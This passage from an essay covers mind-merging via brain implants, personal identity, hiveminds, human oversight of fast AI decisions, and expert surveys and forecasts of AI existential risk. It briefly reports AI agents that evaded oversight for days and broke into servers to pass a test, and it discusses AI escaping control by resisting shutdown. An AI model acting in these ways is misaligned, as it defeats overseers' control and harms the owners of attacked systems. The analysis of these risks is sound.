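Thoughts have no shared format that would let a cable carry them between brains the way it carries files between computers. Two people may both know what a dog is, but different cells are involved in each brain, and each person's idea of a dog depends on the dogs they have met. Even a single brain's signals drift over time, and Chip.pl reports that Neuralink's participants had been spending about 55 minutes per week recalibrating their implants.

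Recent results suggest that each brain's code is less private than this implies, at least for movement. Neuralink moved a trained model from one participant to another with 99% of its settings unchanged, and it outperformed the second participant's existing software, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) trained a single model on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people, and the model helped with new decoding tasks.

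However, movement is the easiest case, because everyone's motor cortex controls a similar body and researchers can check a decoder by seeing whether the cursor reaches the target. They have no such check for a decoder of someone's sense of what her mother was like. And although moving a decoder between patients helps a computer interpret both patients' brain signals, it doesn't help the patients understand each other.

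Reading a signal from a brain is easier than writing a thought into one. A decoder can detect which way someone wants to move from the activity of a few hundred cells. To create a thought, a device would have to produce the right pattern across a great many cells, but a pulse from an electrode stimulates whichever cells are nearby. The receiving brain would also interpret the pattern using its own memories, so the same signal might remind one person of her childhood home and mean nothing to another.

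Even if engineers solved all of this and two people could know each other's thoughts perfectly, they could still want different things. A divorcing couple, for example, may understand each other very well and both want the house. Better communication would help people with linked minds avoid misunderstandings, but they would still need compatible goals or a way to enforce a compromise, as AI systems would if they merged by agreement.

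### Whether the person would survive

Susan Schneider, who warned about networks of AI services that nobody controls, also doubts that merging with AI would save anyone. In *Artificial You* (2019), she considers someone who replaces parts of her brain with chips, one after another, to keep up with machines. At some point, the replacements may change her so much that the original person no longer exists, which would mean they had ended her life.

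Whether this is right depends on what a person is. If you are your living brain, you can't survive the replacement of too much of it. If you are a pattern of memories and character, you might survive a change of material but not a sudden change in the pattern. A problem for the second view is that a computer could hold two copies of your pattern, and they can't both be you. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether chips can support conscious experience, so a patient might seem to recover perfectly but no longer be conscious. She doesn't claim to have proved that merging is fatal, but she thinks people should be very cautious because it might be.

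The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason to worry less about merging. As Danaher and Petersen explain his view, you are the same person as ten years ago only because a chain of overlapping memories, beliefs and intentions connects you to that earlier self. The chain can be stronger or weaker, and no deeper fact settles whether you have survived. If he is right, a merger might be no worse than growing up, provided it changed someone just as slowly. This is a good reply for slow changes, but people trying to keep pace with AI might have to change quickly.

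Christine Korsgaard answers Parfit with an argument about action. A person has many conflicting desires but only one body, so she has to settle on one plan, and that practical need makes her a single agent whatever the truth about her memories. Tim Christie makes a similar argument from the biological fact that each human being is a separate organism. Danaher and Petersen reply that some people, including the philosopher Galen Strawson, don't experience themselves as continuing over time. But Strawson is describing how his life feels. As Korsgaard's argument implies, he still has to decide what to do with one body.

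Both Korsgaard and Christie accept that technology could change the facts they rely on. On Korsgaard's view, whether an implant was part of a person would depend on whether the brain and the machine had to agree before either could act. An AI system that could spend a user's money while the user slept would be more like a business partner than a part of that person.

### The case for a hivemind

Danaher and Petersen go further and argue that a hivemind could be good. They distinguish rational unity, in which members share beliefs, aims and plans, from phenomenological unity, in which they share experiences. Both come in degrees. A long-married couple may have a lot of rational unity, and the Hogan twins seem to have some phenomenological unity. At the extreme, members would merge into the group and no longer count morally as separate individuals.

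Danaher and Petersen first ask readers to keep an open mind, because most Europeans in the late 1700s held moral views that almost nobody defends now, and today's attachment to the individual could be mistaken too. They give four reasons for wanting a hivemind. It would allow a closeness that even lovers don't achieve. It would solve problems that no individual can. It would make people less selfish by removing the line between self and others. And it could give people's lives meaning by making them part of something larger that might outlive them.

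The argument about closeness is the most persuasive, because talking is a poor way to share a feeling. The argument about solving problems is weaker, because research teams already solve problems that no member fully understands, without merging their minds.

Merging also wouldn't necessarily end selfishness. Ten people who became one would have no reason to cheat one another, but the new mind could be as selfish towards everyone else as any individual. Merging might not make the members live longer either. Danaher and Petersen point out that companies outlive their founders, but the founders still die.

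Danaher and Petersen respond to the objection that communist and nationalist regimes sacrificed millions of people to the group. They reply that these regimes weren't trying to create a group mind, and that no one should force people to join one. This makes consent essential, but someone who joins completely may no longer exist as a person who could withdraw it.

Danaher and Petersen accept that merging into the group is most like consensual euthanasia or suicide, though parts of the person's experience would carry on in the group. They think a person could rationally agree to this for a great enough good, but advise trying milder forms first and letting members leave while they still can. This sensible advice also concedes much of Schneider's point, because a remedy for human irrelevance shouldn't require humans to die.

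### Who would be in charge

Musk's argument assumes that people who merge with AI would keep some control over it. A test in October 2026 gives an early idea of how this might work. A Neuralink participant who had lost his speech could think "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and an AI agent would do the task on his computer by itself. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that Neuralink presents this as an early example of what a faster link would allow. The man controlled which task was done, but the agent did the work, just as it would have if he had typed the instruction.

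As the machine does more of the thinking, the human's contribution could stop mattering. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions an hour on someone's behalf. She needs 58 seconds to understand each one and two seconds to type an answer, so she can check 60 an hour. If an implant made her answers instantaneous, she could check 62. She would still be approving the other 938 unread, because most of the delay comes from understanding the decisions.

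She could insist on approving every decision, but the system would then make 62 decisions an hour instead of 1,000. Competitors that dropped this rule would win, for the same reason that firms are under pressure to remove people from ordinary jobs. A merged person would face the same choice as a manager with a very fast assistant.

One reply is that she could set only the goals, as a passenger gives a taxi driver an address without approving every turn. But then she would have much less reason for the implant, because she could set the goals just as well with a keyboard.

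Musk also replies by comparing AI to a third layer of the brain, on top of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and basic drives, and the cortex, which does most of the complicated thinking. Although the cortex is more intelligent, much of its activity serves the drives of the older parts, and AI might serve the whole brain in the same way. However, a cortex that ignored hunger would die with its owner, so evolution favoured brains in which the two layers work together. An AI system on a company's servers would survive its user's death, and the company could change the system's goals in the next update.

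A more ambitious reply is that implants could speed people up. If people understood decisions a thousand times faster, the need for their approval would no longer hold the system back. That would require writing to the brain on a scale nobody has come close to, and a device that could improve someone's judgement could also change what she wanted. She might then sincerely approve everything the AI system proposed because the system had made her want to. Hildt (2019), in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces*, treats autonomy as one of the ethical issues that even simple links between brains raise. An implant that can only read signals is much safer in this respect, since the user can still dislike what the machine does.

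Even a merger that worked perfectly would protect only the people who had merged. Only a few dozen people had Neuralink implants in late 2026. If implants gave their users a real advantage, the first people to get them might keep their influence over AI and gain power over the billions of people without implants.

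## What experts and forecasters believe

Musk wants people to merge with machines because he thinks AI threatens humanity's existence. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers, forecasters and the public about that danger, and some well-known people have given their own odds. The answers can show how common the worry is among people who know the technology, but nobody can check them against past cases because the event has never happened.

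### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% responded, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them.

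The main question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can double when only a few change their minds. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

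Researchers also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between only 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably echo published surveys, so their answers aren't 241 additional expert opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot for the odds may get the false impression that researchers agree.

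Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitations didn't mention risk, and that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but it also means many answers came from people who had barely considered the subject.

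Selection can strongly affect survey results when respondents have chosen to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. One version of the AI Impacts question in 2023 was specifically about disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median answer was 10%, twice that of the general question, even though the general question covers every disaster that the narrower one does. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the difference is as large as the whole rise in the median between 2023 and 2024.

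### Forecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI remains just a capable assistant in 2030. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert's estimates were 1% and 10%.

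Disagreement about the speed of progress therefore explains only part of the disagreement about danger. In an earlier exercise, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' figure of 0.12%. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress raised the median expert's figure for 2100 only fivefold.

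*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates from a panel of 272 experts. The panel rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and members could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave misaligned AI a chance of about 17%, or 9% if companies and governments took practical precautions.

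The panel's definition of catastrophe explains much of the difference. It included any event causing a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, while the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold was more than 800 million deaths. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would total about $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining their 24 figures, because the panel didn't estimate joint probabilities and one disaster could involve several of the risks.

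### Questions about control and merger

Most of these surveys ask about deaths or extinction, which could happen without a loss of control, for example if terrorists used an AI system they controlled to design a virus. A YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025 asked about control more directly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity, so at least a tenth of respondents thought the first was likely but not the second. The survey doesn't give a probability, because "likely" can mean anything from slightly more than even odds to near certainty.

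The list of 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues used also includes "loss of human agency". The definition in *Unmitigated?* (2026) covers people delegating key decisions to AI and losing control and autonomy as a result, which is close to gradual disempowerment. The panel thought loss of human agency had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical precautions.

None of these surveys reports an answer on whether AI systems, people and machines, or human brains would merge into one collective, so there is no expert consensus on the question to cite. The closest category is "multi-agent risks", but it covers conflict and collusion between AI systems, as well as failures that spread from one to another. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes one panellist as saying that if 100 or 200 agents were linked across continents, "no one would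 know what was going on". That worry is about auditing, and it would apply equally if the agents all had different goals.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the writers had the final say on the report's content.

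Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report's assessment that AI systems might escape everyone's control if they learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts' views on how likely this is "vary widely". AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control but are improving in the relevant areas.

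The report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents did evade oversight for days, one of the abilities on the list, but they didn't stop people from shutting them down.

### Warnings and doubts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. No other prominent warning comes as close to combining loss of control with a machine collective. Removing the agents could be so costly that the takeover would count as a loss of control, even if people eventually succeeded. But a swarm could do this without sharing a plan or acting as a single agent. By saying "might", Amodei also doesn't commit to a probability. The short deadline helps test the warning, though a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence that he was wrong to worry.

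Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, has given a figure "way above 50%". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

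Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks large language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world or plan well enough. He also argues that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate, since people evolved that desire as social animals and engineers needn't build it into machines. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also thinks language models reason too unreliably to become superintelligent just by growing larger. He still supports strict regulation, because he thinks unreliable AI is already dangerous in human hands. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says constant talk of doom scares people away from investments that would make AI safer.

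LeCun's point about dominance is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone makes a machine hostile. It is less effective against the argument that humans could lose control gradually, since that could happen without AI that wants power. It also doesn't cover systems that seek power as a means to something else, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into servers to pass a test. Huang's argument is about the effects of the warnings and doesn't show that they are false.

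These figures answer different questions, as the following table shows.

| Source of the figure | Event | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over 10% of people die because of AI, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Misaligned AI causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | About 17% (mean) |
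| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei, in an earlier interview | Catastrophe for civilisation, from AI itself or from how people use it | None | 10–25% |

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the interview with Amodei. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. If one person gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives any loss of control this century a 50% chance, the average of 30% isn't the probability of either event.

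### Commercial interests

AI companies may gain from warnings about AI, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful and because strict rules can burden smaller competitors. But warnings also make regulation more likely and frighten customers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded more worried in private. Outsiders can't check what executives say privately, but someone who has just left has less reason to advertise the product.

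The sceptics have interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and LeCun has started a company to develop an alternative to language models. Safety organisations raise money from people who take the danger seriously. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please its funders because it has found funding easily, but an organisation can share its funders' assumptions without trying to please them. These interests don't show who is right, but they are a reason to put more weight on arguments and predictions that outsiders can check than on anyone's reputation.

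### The forecasters' record

Recent forecasts about AI have often been too cautious. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

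Other results are mixed. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says forecasters were about right on test scores for 2025, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Experts have also been far too early, as when Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The questions are so similar that the 56-year gap suggests many respondents don't have a settled view. The first date has also moved 19 years earlier since the 2016 survey, which put it at 2061.

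Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, have argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. AI Impacts replies that every policy, including doing nothing, relies on some guess about the future. That is a fair reason to ask experts for estimates, but not to treat risks of 5% and 10% as meaningfully different. A good record of forecasting AI test scores is also little evidence that someone can predict extinction.

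### Multiplying assumptions

Another way to estimate a risk is to break it into steps. If five steps are independent and each has a 70% chance, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

However, the steps often share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each step has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 50% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

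½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 31%.

If a single cause settled all five steps together, the chance of all five happening would be 70%. But some causes have opposite effects on different steps. Fierce competition, for example, makes people more likely to hand decisions to AI but makes AI systems less likely to merge, so multiplying the separate chances of those two outcomes could give too high an answer. Forecasters can avoid both mistakes by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

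The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which considered the period up to 2070.

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| Very capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Preventing it from seeking power is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% |
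| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to individual steps. Raising either of the 40% figures to 80% would double it.

Critics such as Nate Soares objected that splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities makes the final estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true and someone divides it into ten steps. Each step would need a probability of about 93%, but many people hesitate to give numbers that high. If they give each step 85%, the result is about 20%. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same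 disaster.

A pessimist could use the same trick to make disaster look likely, by listing five things that must all go right for humanity to stay in control, giving each a 70% chance, and concluding that the chance of disaster is 83%. Dividing a claim into steps is still useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who both say 5% may have different reasons, and evidence that reassures one might not affect the other. A forecaster can also estimate the whole claim directly and, if the result differs from the step-by-step estimate, look for the reason.

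Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, however they are related. If someone gives loss of control a 20% chance and a merger of AI systems a 5% chance, the chance of both is at most 5%, and it would be 1% if the two were independent. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often break this rule because added detail makes a story easier to believe. A story in which machines unite and then seize power may therefore feel more likely than loss of control alone, even though loss of control could also happen without the machines uniting.
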